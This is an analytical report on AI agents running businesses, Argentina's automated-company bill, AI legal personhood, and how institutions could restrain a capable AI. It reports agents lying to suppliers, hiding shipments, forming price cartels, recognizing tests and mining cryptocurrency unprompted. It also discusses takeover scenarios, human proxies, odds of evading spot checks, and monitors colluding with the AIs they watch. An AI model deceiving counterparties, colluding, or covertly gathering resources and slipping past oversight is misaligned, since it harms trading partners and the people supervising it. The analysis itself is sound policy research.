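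Claude Opus 5 finished the year with an average of $11,182, which TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported as a record in early August. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in September, gives higher averages of $15,515 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and $14,428 for the cheaper GPT-6 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the older Opus 5.

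The cost of running the models matters much less here. A simulated year costs $810 with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. After subtracting these costs and the starting $500, Astra made about $14,200 and GPT-6 Sol about $13,800.

Some of the same models took part in the simulation and in the real trials. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged $9,619 in the simulation but brought in no revenue in either of Bottleneck's experiments. Grok 4.5 averaged $3,887, compared with the $5 it paid itself. Part of the explanation is time. GPT-5.6 Sol's simulated profit works out at about $25 a day, so even at that rate it would have made only $75 in Bottleneck's three days. The larger difference is probably in who supplied the customers:

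| Trial | Who supplied the accounts | Where the customers came from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Anthropic's office | A loss |
| Project Vend, second phase | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Mostly Anthropic's offices | Few loss-making weeks |
| Project Deal | Anthropic and its employees | The other employees | Just over $4,000 in trades |
| Bottleneck, one agent | Bottleneck Labs | The agent had to add to 61 users | No revenue |
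| Bottleneck, seven agents | Bottleneck Labs | The agents had to find them | No revenue |
| Vending-Bench 2 | The simulation | The simulation | Up to $15,515 on average |

Bottleneck's agents had a legal business behind them, somewhere to put the money and, in the second trial, good tools, but they had no willing buyers. Unlike a vending machine, which people walk past even if its operator doesn't know how to advertise, a new website has no passing traffic.

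Lack of competence only partly explains this result. A human with $300 and no reputation would also struggle to sell code audits to strangers in three days, and Bottleneck did not test a human for comparison. Its trials also predate stronger models such as Claude Fable 5.2, so they are weak evidence of what an agent could do with several months and a better product.

### False quotes and price cartels

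The simulation gives agents plenty of opportunities to cheat, and many take them. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows it deliberately made the figure up. By this standard, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers.

In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for and failed to get. The new supplier matched the $1.00. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its last distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge it for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its own notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. It also refused refunds to most customers who asked for them.

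A second version of the test puts several agents' machines at the same location. Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel, an agreement among competitors to keep prices high, in all six of its games. The earlier Opus 4.6 had done the same, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. Price-fixing is a crime in the United States, so a real company whose agent did this could face prosecution. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, which gave up possible income but would spare a company using it that legal risk.

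Agents do not seem to need to be dishonest to earn well. GPT-6 Astra has the highest average in Andon's September results, and Andon never found it lying. Grok 4.7 misbehaved in more ways than GPT-6 Sol and made almost $4,000 less. The rules may encourage cheating, because only the bank balance on the last day counts. A real business rarely has such a definite end.

The results also may not predict real conduct, because some models recognize that they are in a test. Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. It recalled details from the paper that describes the test, and it suspected that its suppliers were fake and that customers' complaints were test questions. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its score may therefore understate how well it would run a real shop. A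 model may also lie more readily to a supplier it thinks is imaginary. The Qwen agent, however, sent invoices to real people whose names it had found itself.

In all of these trials, people had told the agents to trade or make money. Researchers affiliated with Alibaba have reported that an agent they were training began to mine cryptocurrency without any such instruction.

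## Whether the law should give AI standing of its own

An AI agent has always had to act in the name of a human or a company. A legislature could change that by letting an AI own property, make contracts and sue in its own name. Four American states have ruled this out, but in 2026 Argentina's government announced a plan that sounded very close to allowing it.

### Argentina's "non-human corporation"

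On June 3, 2026, President Javier Milei and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, wrote in the Financial Times that Argentina would create the "non-human corporation". According to the Daily Maverick, AI agents or robots would own and operate such a company, and human shareholders would be optional. Milei presented it as the successor to the limited liability company, which he traced to the Dutch East India Company of 1602. He also promised to leave AI unregulated and to keep company taxes low.

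The bill itself, which the government had sent to the Senate a few days earlier as part of a general reform of company law, is more modest. Article 14, quoted in Infobae's *Sociedades automatizadas y responsabilidad penal* (2026), defines an "automated company" as one that needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the bill, gave supermarkets without cashiers as an existing example. An automated company must pay for any damage its algorithms or AI agents cause. Other articles create a legal form for DAOs, organizations whose members vote on a blockchain.

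Neither form would make an AI a legal person. The company would hold the rights, duties and assets, much as Clipworks LLC does while software runs its business. *Milei busca presentar a Argentina como un “campo de experimentación”* (Culshaw, 2026) describes the bill as giving AI legal personality, which fits Milei's announcement better than the bill's text.

The bill also requires more humans than Milei suggested. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* that a DAO needs a human representative to sign for it. It also needs a human promoter, who sets it up and has unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. This liability ends once the company is properly registered, so it protects creditors less than it seems to.

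Accounts conflict on whether Argentina's proposed automated company would need a human administrator. Corporate lawyers cited in CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* said that it would, and that the administrator would have to supervise any decisions left to AI. But researchers at the University of Buenos Aires concluded that the original text allowed a board made up entirely of AI agents, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados operadas por inteligencia artificial*.

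The government abandoned Milei's plan for companies with no human in charge after eleven weeks. Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*, reported on August 11 that a Senate committee had resumed debate on the bill despite criticism. Eight days later, iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reported that automated companies would have to name a responsible person.

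As of early December 2026, the bill is not law. It was still in the Senate in October, and it is not on the agenda for Congress's extraordinary session in December. Ámbito's *Presupuesto 2027, Súper RIGI, ley de Soberanía y más* (2026) lists all 11 agenda items. El Litoral's *Con Presupuesto y reforma electoral en la mira* (2026) reports that Congress can debate only the listed items, so the bill will have to wait until 2027 unless Milei adds it. A separate bill in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies, but its title includes "human responsibility".

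### Milei and Harari

Milei's first argument was that AI firms will set up wherever the law suits them, so a country that offers them a legal form will attract investment. Ámbito's *La sociedad automatizada es lo que Argentina necesita*, an opinion piece supporting the bill, says that such firms now go to Delaware, Singapore or Switzerland. In July, the president's office told reporters that no company had yet made a commitment connected to the bill.

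The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper. He argued that legal personhood would give an AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems, because so much activity in them requires being a legal person. If the AI did harm, there might be no human to hold accountable, and imprisoning a machine would be meaningless. Harari warned that a country could become an "AI-state", whose people lived under the rule of non-human corporations. He compared this to Batavia, now Jakarta, where the Dutch East India Company governed people for its own profit.

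Milei answered that personhood would make AI easier to govern. He argued that AI agents will do business in any case, and that officials have more power over something the law recognizes. They can monitor a company, fine it, seize its assets or dissolve it. He added that Harari's own book *Sapiens* had praised limited liability as one of humanity's most ingenious inventions. Steven Boykey Sidley, a columnist at the Daily Maverick, dislikes Milei's deregulation but accepts his argument for personhood. If an unidentified agent empties someone's bank account, Sidley writes, there is nobody to summon, fine or shut down.

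The case for making an AI agent a legal person depends largely on whether it has a principal. If the office supplies company's agent empties an account, the victim can already sue the company, so making the agent a person would only add a second defendant, one with no money. Milei's answer is more convincing for an AI with no principal. But that AI would have to come forward and register, and it would do so only if registration gave it something useful, such as a bank account or contracts that courts would enforce.

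Those benefits are the powers that worry Harari. Nobody would join a register that offered no benefits, so the law can't make such an AI more visible without also making it more powerful. The president's office relied on the same incentive when critics objected that DAOs would have to identify their members, replying that anonymous DAOs could carry on outside the new system but without its legal benefits. An AI that makes money by fraud has less use for courts than one that sells paperclips, so the register would probably miss many of the AIs that most need watching.

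How much power legal standing would add is also uncertain, because an AI can already run a company if a compliant human signs for it. Even if agents had "no more rights or freedoms than a laptop computer", as Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, proposes, an agent's owner could own a company and do whatever the agent recommended. Standing would remove the human who might refuse, and LoPucki considers that human an important restraint.

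### Punishing a company with nobody in it

Like an AI, a company cannot go to prison, but the people who run it can. In *Milei vs. Harari*, a lawyer's commentary on their exchange, Tomeo (2026) warns against weakening principles that have worked for decades.

According to an Infobae article, Argentina's law on corporate crime has a structural gap that judges cannot close by interpretation. The law, in force since 2018, covers bribery and a short list of other offenses, but it assumes that a human offered or promised the bribe. If an automated company's software paid a foreign official to win a contract, prosecutors might therefore be unable to convict even the company. A legislature could close the gap by treating what the software did as the company's act, as contract law often does.

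Naming a responsible human is difficult because a DAO's members might approve the bribe in a vote that its legal representative had no power to stop. Punishing him for it would conflict with the principle that criminal penalties should fall on whoever committed the act. But if he could veto everything, a human would be running the company after all. A reasonable compromise is to punish him for his own failures, such as letting the software make unlimited payments. This works only if he can supervise the software in practice, which he could not do if he had to read ten thousand transactions a day.

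A company can be fined even if no human can be found. To deter an AI that cares only about its expected income, the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught has to exceed the gain. If a bribe would bring in $50,000 of profit and has a 25% chance of being caught, the fine has to be more than $200,000. A company with only $80,000 can't pay that much, so its expected loss is at most $20,000 and it would pay the bribe.

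Only fines would deter a paperclip maximizer, as with a company run by people who care only about money. Most people also fear prison and disgrace. Today's agents may be harder to deter than a paperclip maximizer, because they are less consistent and can forget why they stopped doing something. Anthropic's AI shopkeeper, for example, agreed that its discounts made no sense but was offering them again within days.

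### A shield for the owners

Harari fears an AI that escapes human control, but an automated company could also help humans who want to escape liability. The investor Dave Blundin, whom Sidley cites as a supporter of AI personhood, says the world's largest asset manager has a 99.9% accurate AI adviser but can't use it in the United States for fear of lawsuits over the other 0.1%.

If such an adviser answered a million questions, it would get about 1,000 wrong. If each mistake cost a client $5,000, the losses would total $5 million. A firm that had to cover those losses would use the adviser only if the service earned more than that. But if the firm could put the adviser into a separate company with $100,000 in assets, the clients would bear the other $4.9 million. Blundin offers the adviser as a reason to give AI standing, but it also illustrates well what the critics fear.

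An ordinary subsidiary also has limited liability, so this objection matters only if an automated company offers further protection. That protection would come from replacing managers, who may be personally liable for reckless advice, with software that has no money to pay damages. iProfesional's *¿Puede una empresa dejar sus decisiones en manos de la inteligencia artificial?* argues that the law has long accepted limited liability but has never accepted that nobody should answer for what a company does.

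The bill's supporters deny that it would have this effect. According to the Ámbito piece, an automated company would still have partners, and courts could attribute liability to whoever designed and deployed the system. If that is right, its owners would be no better protected than the owners of any other company. But the original bill made the company answer for damage from its own assets, and the Senate debate turned to what would happen when those assets were not enough. The Buenos Aires researchers also warned that if the responsible humans are too removed from the consequences, they may cut back on supervision to save money.

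### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein make a different case for AI rights. They want a misaligned AI, one whose goals humans do not share, to have something to lose if it is capable enough to threaten humans. Without rights, they argue, humans and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma, like a buyer and a seller with no court to enforce their deal. Each does better by disabling the other, although both would prefer peace to a fight. Rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm would allow a long series of small trades, which could be worth more than an attack.

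Salib and Goldstein think that protecting an AI from needless harm, as the law protects some animals, would do little to deter it from attacking, because this would not give it any gains from cooperation that it could lose. The right to make contracts would provide such gains, but only if the AI could also keep what it earned. If people could take its money whenever they liked, it would have no reason to value future sales.

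A large gap in power would change both values in their model, the 5,000 for attacking a peaceful opponent and the 3 for each trade. If we assume for illustration that a failed attack is worth nothing, the value of attacking is 5,000 multiplied by the AI's chance of winning. A much stronger AI would probably also gain less from trading with humans, because it could do more for itself. The last column therefore reduces the value of each trade to 0.3.

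| AI's chance of winning | Value of attacking | Trades needed to outweigh it, at 3 each | Trades needed, at 0.3 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 167 | 1,667 |
| 50% | 2,500 | 834 | 8,334 |
| 100% | 5,000 | 1,667 | 16,667 |

These totals leave out discounting. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000, or 300 at the lower value. The AI would then attack once its chance of winning passed 60%, or 6% if it had little to gain from trade.

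Property would make the AI more cautious. Suppose it had saved 2,000, which it would lose if its attack failed. It would then need a 71% chance of winning for an attack to be worthwhile, or 33% at the lower value of trade. So savings help most when the AI gains little from future trade, which is when the rest of the argument is weakest. However, an AI could also spend its savings on improving its chances, and the model doesn't show which effect would be larger.

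The argument is therefore reasonable for an AI that could do serious damage but would probably lose a war. Legal standing gives little protection against an AI that expects to win. If the AI is very weak, humans are the ones tempted to cheat, because they could let it build a profitable business and then confiscate it.

An AI would also have to believe that its rights would last. A legislature that gave it the right to own property could take that right away after an election or the first scandal involving a different AI. Human owners of companies face a similar risk, but they can vote and move their money abroad. If the AI expected to lose its rights in five years, it would count only five years of trade, even if Salib and Goldstein's series of trades was meant to last longer.

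### Registration, insurance and limited rights

A legislature could stop short of full standing and begin by giving each AI an official identity, with no right to own anything. Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, suggested that Argentina's bill specify a digital ID for agents to use when dealing with people and companies.

With an ID, the discount chain could identify the AI it was dealing with, but not how many copies were running. The law could make every copy answerable under the same registration, so that if any of them cheated, the chain could claim against a deposit held for all of them. This would give the AI a reason to control its copies, but claims over one faulty copy could use up the deposit and leave other customers with nothing to claim against.

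**Compulsory capital or insurance** is meant to solve the problem of a company too poor to pay for the damage it causes. Suppose Clipworks has assets of $100,000 and its machines have a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 million fire. A $5,000 inspection would remove the risk and so prevent $10,000 of expected damage. But Clipworks can lose only the $100,000 it has, so the inspection would save it just $1,000 and it won't buy one. It would do so only if it had at least $500,000 to lose.

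A law could require that much capital, but this would keep out most small firms. Insurance is cheaper. An insurer covering the full $1 million would charge at least $10,000 a year without the inspection and could charge far less with it, so Clipworks would choose the inspection. Insurers have long records of fires, but nobody has much data on AI-run companies, and no insurer could cover the kind of disaster Salib and Goldstein have in mind. Minuto Uno's *Del código al daño real* criticizes Argentina's bill for requiring neither insurance nor a record of each decision. Delaware's proposal is better on this point because it requires enough capital and an activity log.

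Another possibility is limited-purpose personhood, in which an AI has only the rights it needs for a particular business. A paperclip-making AI might be able to buy wire, sell clips and sue over unpaid bills, but not lend money, own other companies or pay for political campaigns. This would answer part of Harari's objection, because legal status would let the AI do fewer things. Salib and Goldstein's argument would still hold, since it depends only on the rights that make trade possible.

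Limits of this kind have worked badly before. English law once restricted each company to the purposes stated when it was formed. In 1875 the House of Lords held that a company's contract to finance a railway in Belgium was void, even if every shareholder had approved it, because the company had been set up to make railway carriages. Outsiders could therefore lose their contracts because of a document they had never read. Companies responded by listing every purpose they could think of, and Parliament eventually protected outsiders from the rule. A discount chain buying from a limited-purpose AI would face the same risk, unless the law penalized the AI for exceeding its limits and left the sale intact. Even with such limits, the AI could use its profits to pay a human lobbyist.

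### Two kinds of legal person

All these halfway forms treat personhood as something the law can create, adjust and take back. Alexander and colleagues call this fictional personhood. The usual example is a company, which can own a steelworks but exists because of the law and can be ended by it. When a legislature makes a river a person, the new person is, strictly speaking, an organization that acts for the river. The river itself existed before the law and would remain if the legislature repealed it.

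Humans are persons of another kind, whose rights rest on facts about what they are, which the law recognizes. International bodies call this recognition "legal identity." It normally starts when a birth is registered and ends when a death certificate is issued. It brings basic rights, including the right to life, due process, and freedom from slavery.

Alexander and colleagues accept that the law can probably manage today's AI disputes while treating AI as an object. They expect more trouble from future systems that behave much more like people. Someone might want to marry a companion robot, leave it an inheritance or set it free, and none of these makes sense for an object. If courts invented a different exception for each case, the law would become inconsistent.

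Milei's answer to Harari works only for fictional personhood. Officials can dissolve a company that breaks the law and sell its machines, but they cannot do that to something with a right to life and freedom from slavery. An AI with legal identity would probably be entitled to a hearing before anyone switched it off, and its creditors could take its paperclips but not sell the AI itself. Salib and Goldstein's case depends on an AI being able to trade and keep its earnings. Companies can already do both, so the case doesn't require legal identity.

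Legal identity would also be hard to apply to software. Birth and death certificates rely on the state being able to tell individuals apart and on death being permanent. A registrar would have to decide whether each copy of an AI needed its own certificate, and a court would have to decide whether deleting the original counted as a death if copies remained.

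## How far human institutions limit a capable AI

The dispute over legal standing matters only if the lack of it holds AIs back. The case that it does has four steps:

1. Acting on a large scale takes resources, such as steel, electricity and computing power.
2. People hold resources through institutions, such as property law, banks and companies.
3. These institutions deal only with humans and companies.
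4. So an AI without legal standing cannot act on a large scale on its own.

*The Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes a separate payment system for AI agents, describes the obstacle similarly. It adds that even an agent behind a shell company still depends on human directors or beneficiaries. The conclusion follows from the first three steps, but all three have exceptions, and a capable AI would look for them.

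### What large-scale action takes

A paperclip maximizer needs resources. The steel for ten billion clips would fill more than 300 trucks. *How to Count AIs* calls the general claim that AIs need resources the "resource constraint thesis" and stresses computing power, which an AI needs to run. The article treats this need as helpful to the law. It proposes companies that humans own and AIs run, and expects the AIs to obey the law so that their companies don't lose their assets in court.

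Other kinds of influence are much easier for an AI to gain. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) distinguishes economic power, which works through banks, capital markets and supply chains, from power over information and public narratives, where it finds AI's influence currently most obvious. According to *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, from If Anyone Builds It, an AI once drew hundreds of people to a nonexistent Halloween parade without trying to, and it didn't need a bank account to do so. The four-step argument therefore has little bearing on an AI that only wants to spread a rumor. An AI that wants paperclips needs steel, although influence over people could help it raise the money.

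### Control without ownership

An AI can also use resources that it does not own. Anyone with the secret key to some tokens can move them, and a program can run on a computer without the owner's knowledge. Researchers affiliated with Alibaba found an agent mining cryptocurrency. It must have used somebody else's computers, since it could not own any. This is evidence that an AI can put resources to its own use without legal title and without being told to.

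Marino and Juels argue that acquiring cryptocurrency is "virtually indistinguishable" from acquiring resources in general, because people can so easily exchange it for goods and services. This is closer to true for computing time than for steel wire, because wire suppliers usually want dollars.

How long an AI can keep control of a resource depends on the kind of resource. The owner of copied data still has it and may never notice the copying. Stolen computing time eventually shows up on somebody's bill. A steelworks needs workers, ore and power every day, so nobody could run one secretly for even a week. Institutions therefore have a stronger hold on physical resources, which a paperclip maker needs most, than on digital ones.

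### Humans who act for an AI

Banks and courts insist on dealing with a human or a company, but an AI can still make the decisions and have a person sign for it. People can act for an AI willingly, for pay or without knowing it.

Truth Terminal, an AI that posted on X, asked its followers for financial independence so it could rent its own server. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. Somebody later donated another cryptocurrency, which the AI began to promote. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) reports that an online tracker valued its holdings at $51,107,958 on the day they wrote the passage. They expected most of this value to disappear if the AI started selling, but thought it could easily afford to hire a human. They also thought some of its 250,000 followers would follow its instructions just for fun.

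Truth Terminal is good evidence that people will give an AI money, but much weaker evidence that an AI can manage its own finances. Its wealth came from a token that appeared in response to its posts. CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview with the system's developer, describes it as having limited autonomy to post on X, which is far less than the autonomy to decide how to spend $51 million.

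The AIs in the trials have also had paid and unpaid human help. Andon Labs stocked Anthropic's shop for an hourly fee, and a forum's founder agreed to post for Bottleneck's agent after a few polite emails. The most common helpers are probably people who don't know they are helping an AI. A wire supplier that gets an order from an office supplies company has no reason to ask whether a human wrote it.

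So the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that an AI without legal standing cannot act on a large scale unless a person or company lets it use their name. How much this limits the AI depends on how hard it is to find and keep such helpers.

### Bostrom, Karnofsky, and Yudkowsky and Soares

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagines an AI far ahead of everyone else. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's notes on the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers" such an AI might have: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. An AI with some of these abilities could use them to develop the others, and making money is only one of several routes to power. Bostrom thinks a single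 compliant human would probably be enough to help the AI through its preparations.

Given that definition, he is probably right. An AI that could outwit the rest of the world combined could presumably find one person to sign for it. It is uncertain whether such an AI will exist and how much power its intelligence would bring. The reading group quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had compared the gap between a supercomputer and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between mice and elephants, which have far larger brains but have not taken over the world.

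In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky supposes that AIs are about as capable as skilled humans working remotely, and does not assume superintelligence. He estimates that whoever trained the first such AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population, for about a year each. The copies could earn money from research and financial trading, and the money would pay for more copies.

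Karnofsky accepts that AIs would need property where nobody could shut them down. He expects them to use promises, deception or threats to recruit human allies, who would officially own the buildings and servers. That might make the danger hard for the authorities to detect.

He calculated the number of copies from a model of computing costs, so it depends on that model's assumptions, and he calls his account of how AIs could avoid shutdown "necessarily speculative". Anything the copies earned would legally belong to the company running them, so they would need a way to divert it. Several hundred million new skilled workers would also push down the price of skilled work, though they might still earn an enormous amount in total.

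Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would need very little to begin with. They point out that humans started out naked on the savannah and eventually built nuclear weapons. They expect a superintelligence to build on small advantages much faster, probably through technology that people do not foresee. Money would matter mostly at the start, to pay a human to do physical work.

They are almost certain that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity but don't claim to know how, which makes the prediction hard to test. To support it, they recall that skeptics in 2008 dismissed the idea that a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a much more limited AI, later did so for almost all biological proteins. This is a fair warning against underestimating AI on scientific problems. Unlike predicting a protein's shape, though, buying a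 thousand tonnes of steel requires someone's permission.

### Who could stop a paperclip company

An AI that relies on humans is exposed to their weaknesses. The police can find a human, a creditor can sue her, and she may lose her nerve. Suppose an AI's plans depend on 100 people who know they are helping an AI, and each has a 1% chance per year of going to the authorities. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them does so within a year is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 1,000 people, it is about 0.004%. People who don't know they are helping an AI wouldn't know to report it, but they also have no loyalty to it.

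A particular business makes these limits easier to judge. Suppose that Clipworks LLC sells $1 million worth of paperclips a year. One human owns the company, and she signs whatever the AI gives her. At the discount chain's price of $5,000 per million clips, Clipworks would sell 200 million clips, more than a third of the number that the United States imported in 2021. It would need about 146 tonnes of steel. At least fourteen parties could stop it:

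| Party outside the AI | What it could do | What it would have to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Dismiss the AI | Profits that go into wire and never reach her |
| Bank | Freeze or close the account | Payments that don't fit the business, or an owner who can't explain them |
| Computing provider | Shut off the AI | An unpaid bill, or use that breaks its terms |
| Wire supplier | Stop deliveries | Late payment |
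| Electricity company | Cut off the power | An unpaid bill |
| Landlord | End the lease | Unpaid rent, or damage to the building |
| Repair technicians | Refuse to fix the machines | Unsafe instructions, or a manager whom nobody has met |
| Freight company | Refuse to carry the clips | An unpaid bill, or false shipping papers |
| Discount chains | Stop ordering | Late or brittle clips, or questions that nobody answers |
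| Insurer | Cancel the policy | A false answer about who runs the factory |
| Creditors, through a court | Seize the machines and stock | An unpaid debt |
| Tax office | Seize money | Missing returns, or income that doesn't match them |
| State filing office | Dissolve the company | A missed report or fee |
| Police and regulators | Seize assets and question the owner | A complaint, or evidence of a crime |

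Most entries in the last column are signs of a badly run business. The bank, the insurer and the owner have some reason to ask who makes the decisions, but the wire supplier mainly cares about being paid. Even a party that discovered the AI's role might see no reason to object, because an owner may generally take advice from anyone or anything. These institutions are therefore good at stopping a company that cheats its suppliers, but much less good at stopping an honest one run by an AI. Clipworks could probably trade for years if it paid its bills, though this is a guess because nobody has publicly tested it.

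Clipworks could also replace some parties more easily than others. It could find another wire supplier within days, but it can't choose another tax office. A frozen bank account would do the most damage, because the company could no longer pay any of the other parties. A single complaint to the police could lead to a freeze, so a supplier that became suspicious might matter out of proportion to its share of the business.

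Growth would bring more attention and make the AI easier to notice. A company with sales of $1 billion would have lenders who wanted audited accounts, competitors with lawyers, and journalists asking who was in charge. The authorities would also find it harder to shut down, because hundreds of employees and suppliers would lose money.

Institutions can also change their rules when threatened. In a discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried that an AI trading shares could accumulate trillions of dollars. Another replied that before that happened, the world would permanently close the stock markets and make people sign for shares in person. The prediction is extreme, but governments have much milder options, such as limiting the size of a trader's positions. They would have to recognize the problem in time, though, and they might at first mistake the AI's employer for an unusually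 successful hedge fund.

Some proposals would have firms check for AI agents directly. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends "Know Your Agent" checks, which would cover who stands behind an agent, who can pause it, what it can do, how much it may spend and what evidence links its actions to someone's instructions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry that ties every AI system to an identified person or company, and recommends that organizations admit only registered agents. An unregistered agent would have fewer places to spend its money as more firms joined. Neither proposal would do much about Clipworks if its owner said she made the decisions herself.

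### An AI with an employer

Most AI agents already work for someone, so they don't have to find a human whose name they can use. The office supplies company's agent can use the company's name, bank account, credit and lawyers from its first day. Idaho's and Utah's bans on AI personhood make no difference to it. Its reach depends on what the company lets it do and how closely anyone checks.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) uses a historical example to show that control of an institution can matter more than ability. Leaders of ordinary ability who inherited an autocratic state have done enormous harm, despite understanding little about economics or engineering, because they controlled its budgets, staff and police. By the same reasoning, a mediocre AI in charge of purchasing at a large manufacturer could divert far more steel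 than a brilliant one with only a digital wallet.

Close supervision would largely defeat the purpose of using an agent. As *How to Count AIs* points out, agents make many decisions that no human reviews, and people delegate to them for that reason. Suppose the office supplies company's agent places 400 orders a day, and a manager takes three minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take her 20 hours, so she checks one in ten at random. If she recognizes one in five of the improper orders she checks, each improper order has a 2% chance of discovery.

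If a single improper order had a 98% chance of escaping random checks, an agent that placed two a week would have only about a 12% chance of going undetected for a year. Random checks therefore work fairly well against repeated improper orders but badly against one very large purchase. To prevent such a purchase, the company would need a spending limit that the agent couldn't change.

Some companies may not know they have an agent to supervise. Blycha and colleagues believe that staff at most organizations now use AI agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge. They cite no survey to support this, so the scale is uncertain. If they are right, many agents can use a company's standing even though nobody in charge decided to let them.

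The law gives companies a reason to watch what their AI systems do. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models, claiming that OpenAI had endangered the public by testing them without adequate safeguards. But both disputes arose only after the alleged harm.

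An employed AI is not acting "on its own", so it is not a counterexample to the four-step argument. But limiting the argument to AIs that act on their own makes it less reassuring. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that AI can change who holds power without acting independently, for example by increasing the influence of whoever controls it. The paper also says that concentrated power alone doesn't amount to a catastrophe. Anyone predicting a catastrophe has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail.

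At the office supplies company, somebody would normally see the extra wire on the bank statement and change the agent's permissions. This would fail only if whoever checked the accounts missed it too. Something like this happens in Karnofsky's scenario, where the AIs that people use to monitor other AIs cooperate with the ones they are monitoring. There is no evidence of cooperation on that scale, but agents in Andon Labs' simulation have formed price cartels, so a company would be unwise to assume that one AI will always report another.

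### Capability, numbers and trade

AI agents have become much more capable since 2023. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) treated making money and using it to buy computing power as signs that an AI might be able to spread outside human control. They tested four agents on twelve related tasks, such as setting up a bitcoin wallet, and the agents completed only the easiest ones. Three years later, agents were running shops and filling in the forms to start a company.

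Their earnings have grown less impressively. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on AIs that would pay for their own computing, cites an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. At that rate, it would need about 12 days to earn the $347.50 that Bottleneck's agent probably cost to run for one day. A self-funding agent would also need computing companies to accept its digital currency.

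Institutions probably matter most for AIs of middling ability. A very weak AI has nothing to sell, so its lack of a bank account hardly matters. A stronger one has valuable skills but can sell them only through people, which gives those people leverage over it. Beyond some level of ability, that leverage could weaken. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) observes that licensing, liability and sanctions all depend on someone being able to enforce them, whereas a superintelligence might foresee attempts to restrain it or manipulate the people responsible. Trials and court cases provide evidence only about today's agents, so claims about a superintelligence, including the claim that institutions could still restrain it, are conjecture.

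Adding agents affects an employed AI and an AI with no principal differently. A company that adds a hundred agents doesn't need another signature or bank account, but its managers have the work of a hundred more agents to check. A thousand AIs with no principal, operating behind Clipworks, would still depend on the same owner and bank. Import AI's *Into the mist* (2026) describes Moltbook, a website where tens of thousands of AI agents posted messages to one another, as the first example of agents interacting at such a scale in the real world. Moltbook shows that large groups of agents can form quickly, but posting messages takes far fewer resources than running a factory.

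If AIs traded with one another, they could do some business without a human signing for it. The experiments in *AI Agent Economics* (2026) gave agents limited resources and made them use energy to keep running. The agents had no instructions about economics, but they produced things of value, exchanged resources and sometimes supported one another. This is evidence that AIs may start trading unprompted, at least in an artificial environment where they don't have to deliver physical goods such as steel.

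Trade between AIs would make any income from humans go further. If AIs spend a share s of their income with one another and the rest on things humans sell, such as electricity, chips and wire, each dollar from humans supports 1/(1 − s) dollars of total spending. That is $2 if s is 50% and $20 if s is 95%. AIs that met most of one another's needs could therefore do a great deal with a small outside income, and the authorities would see only a small part of this activity in bank records.

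But AIs would still need some outside income as long as they had to buy electricity from humans. To do without it, they would have to control power stations and chip factories, which are among the hardest things to run without the owner noticing.

AIs would also have trouble trusting one another. Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that humans built market institutions for themselves, and that AI agents still lack the identity and registration systems those institutions rely on. AIs that cheat and then change their names would therefore be a problem for other AIs too, and an AI buying a thousand tonnes of wire from another AI would still have reason to choose a seller it could take to court.
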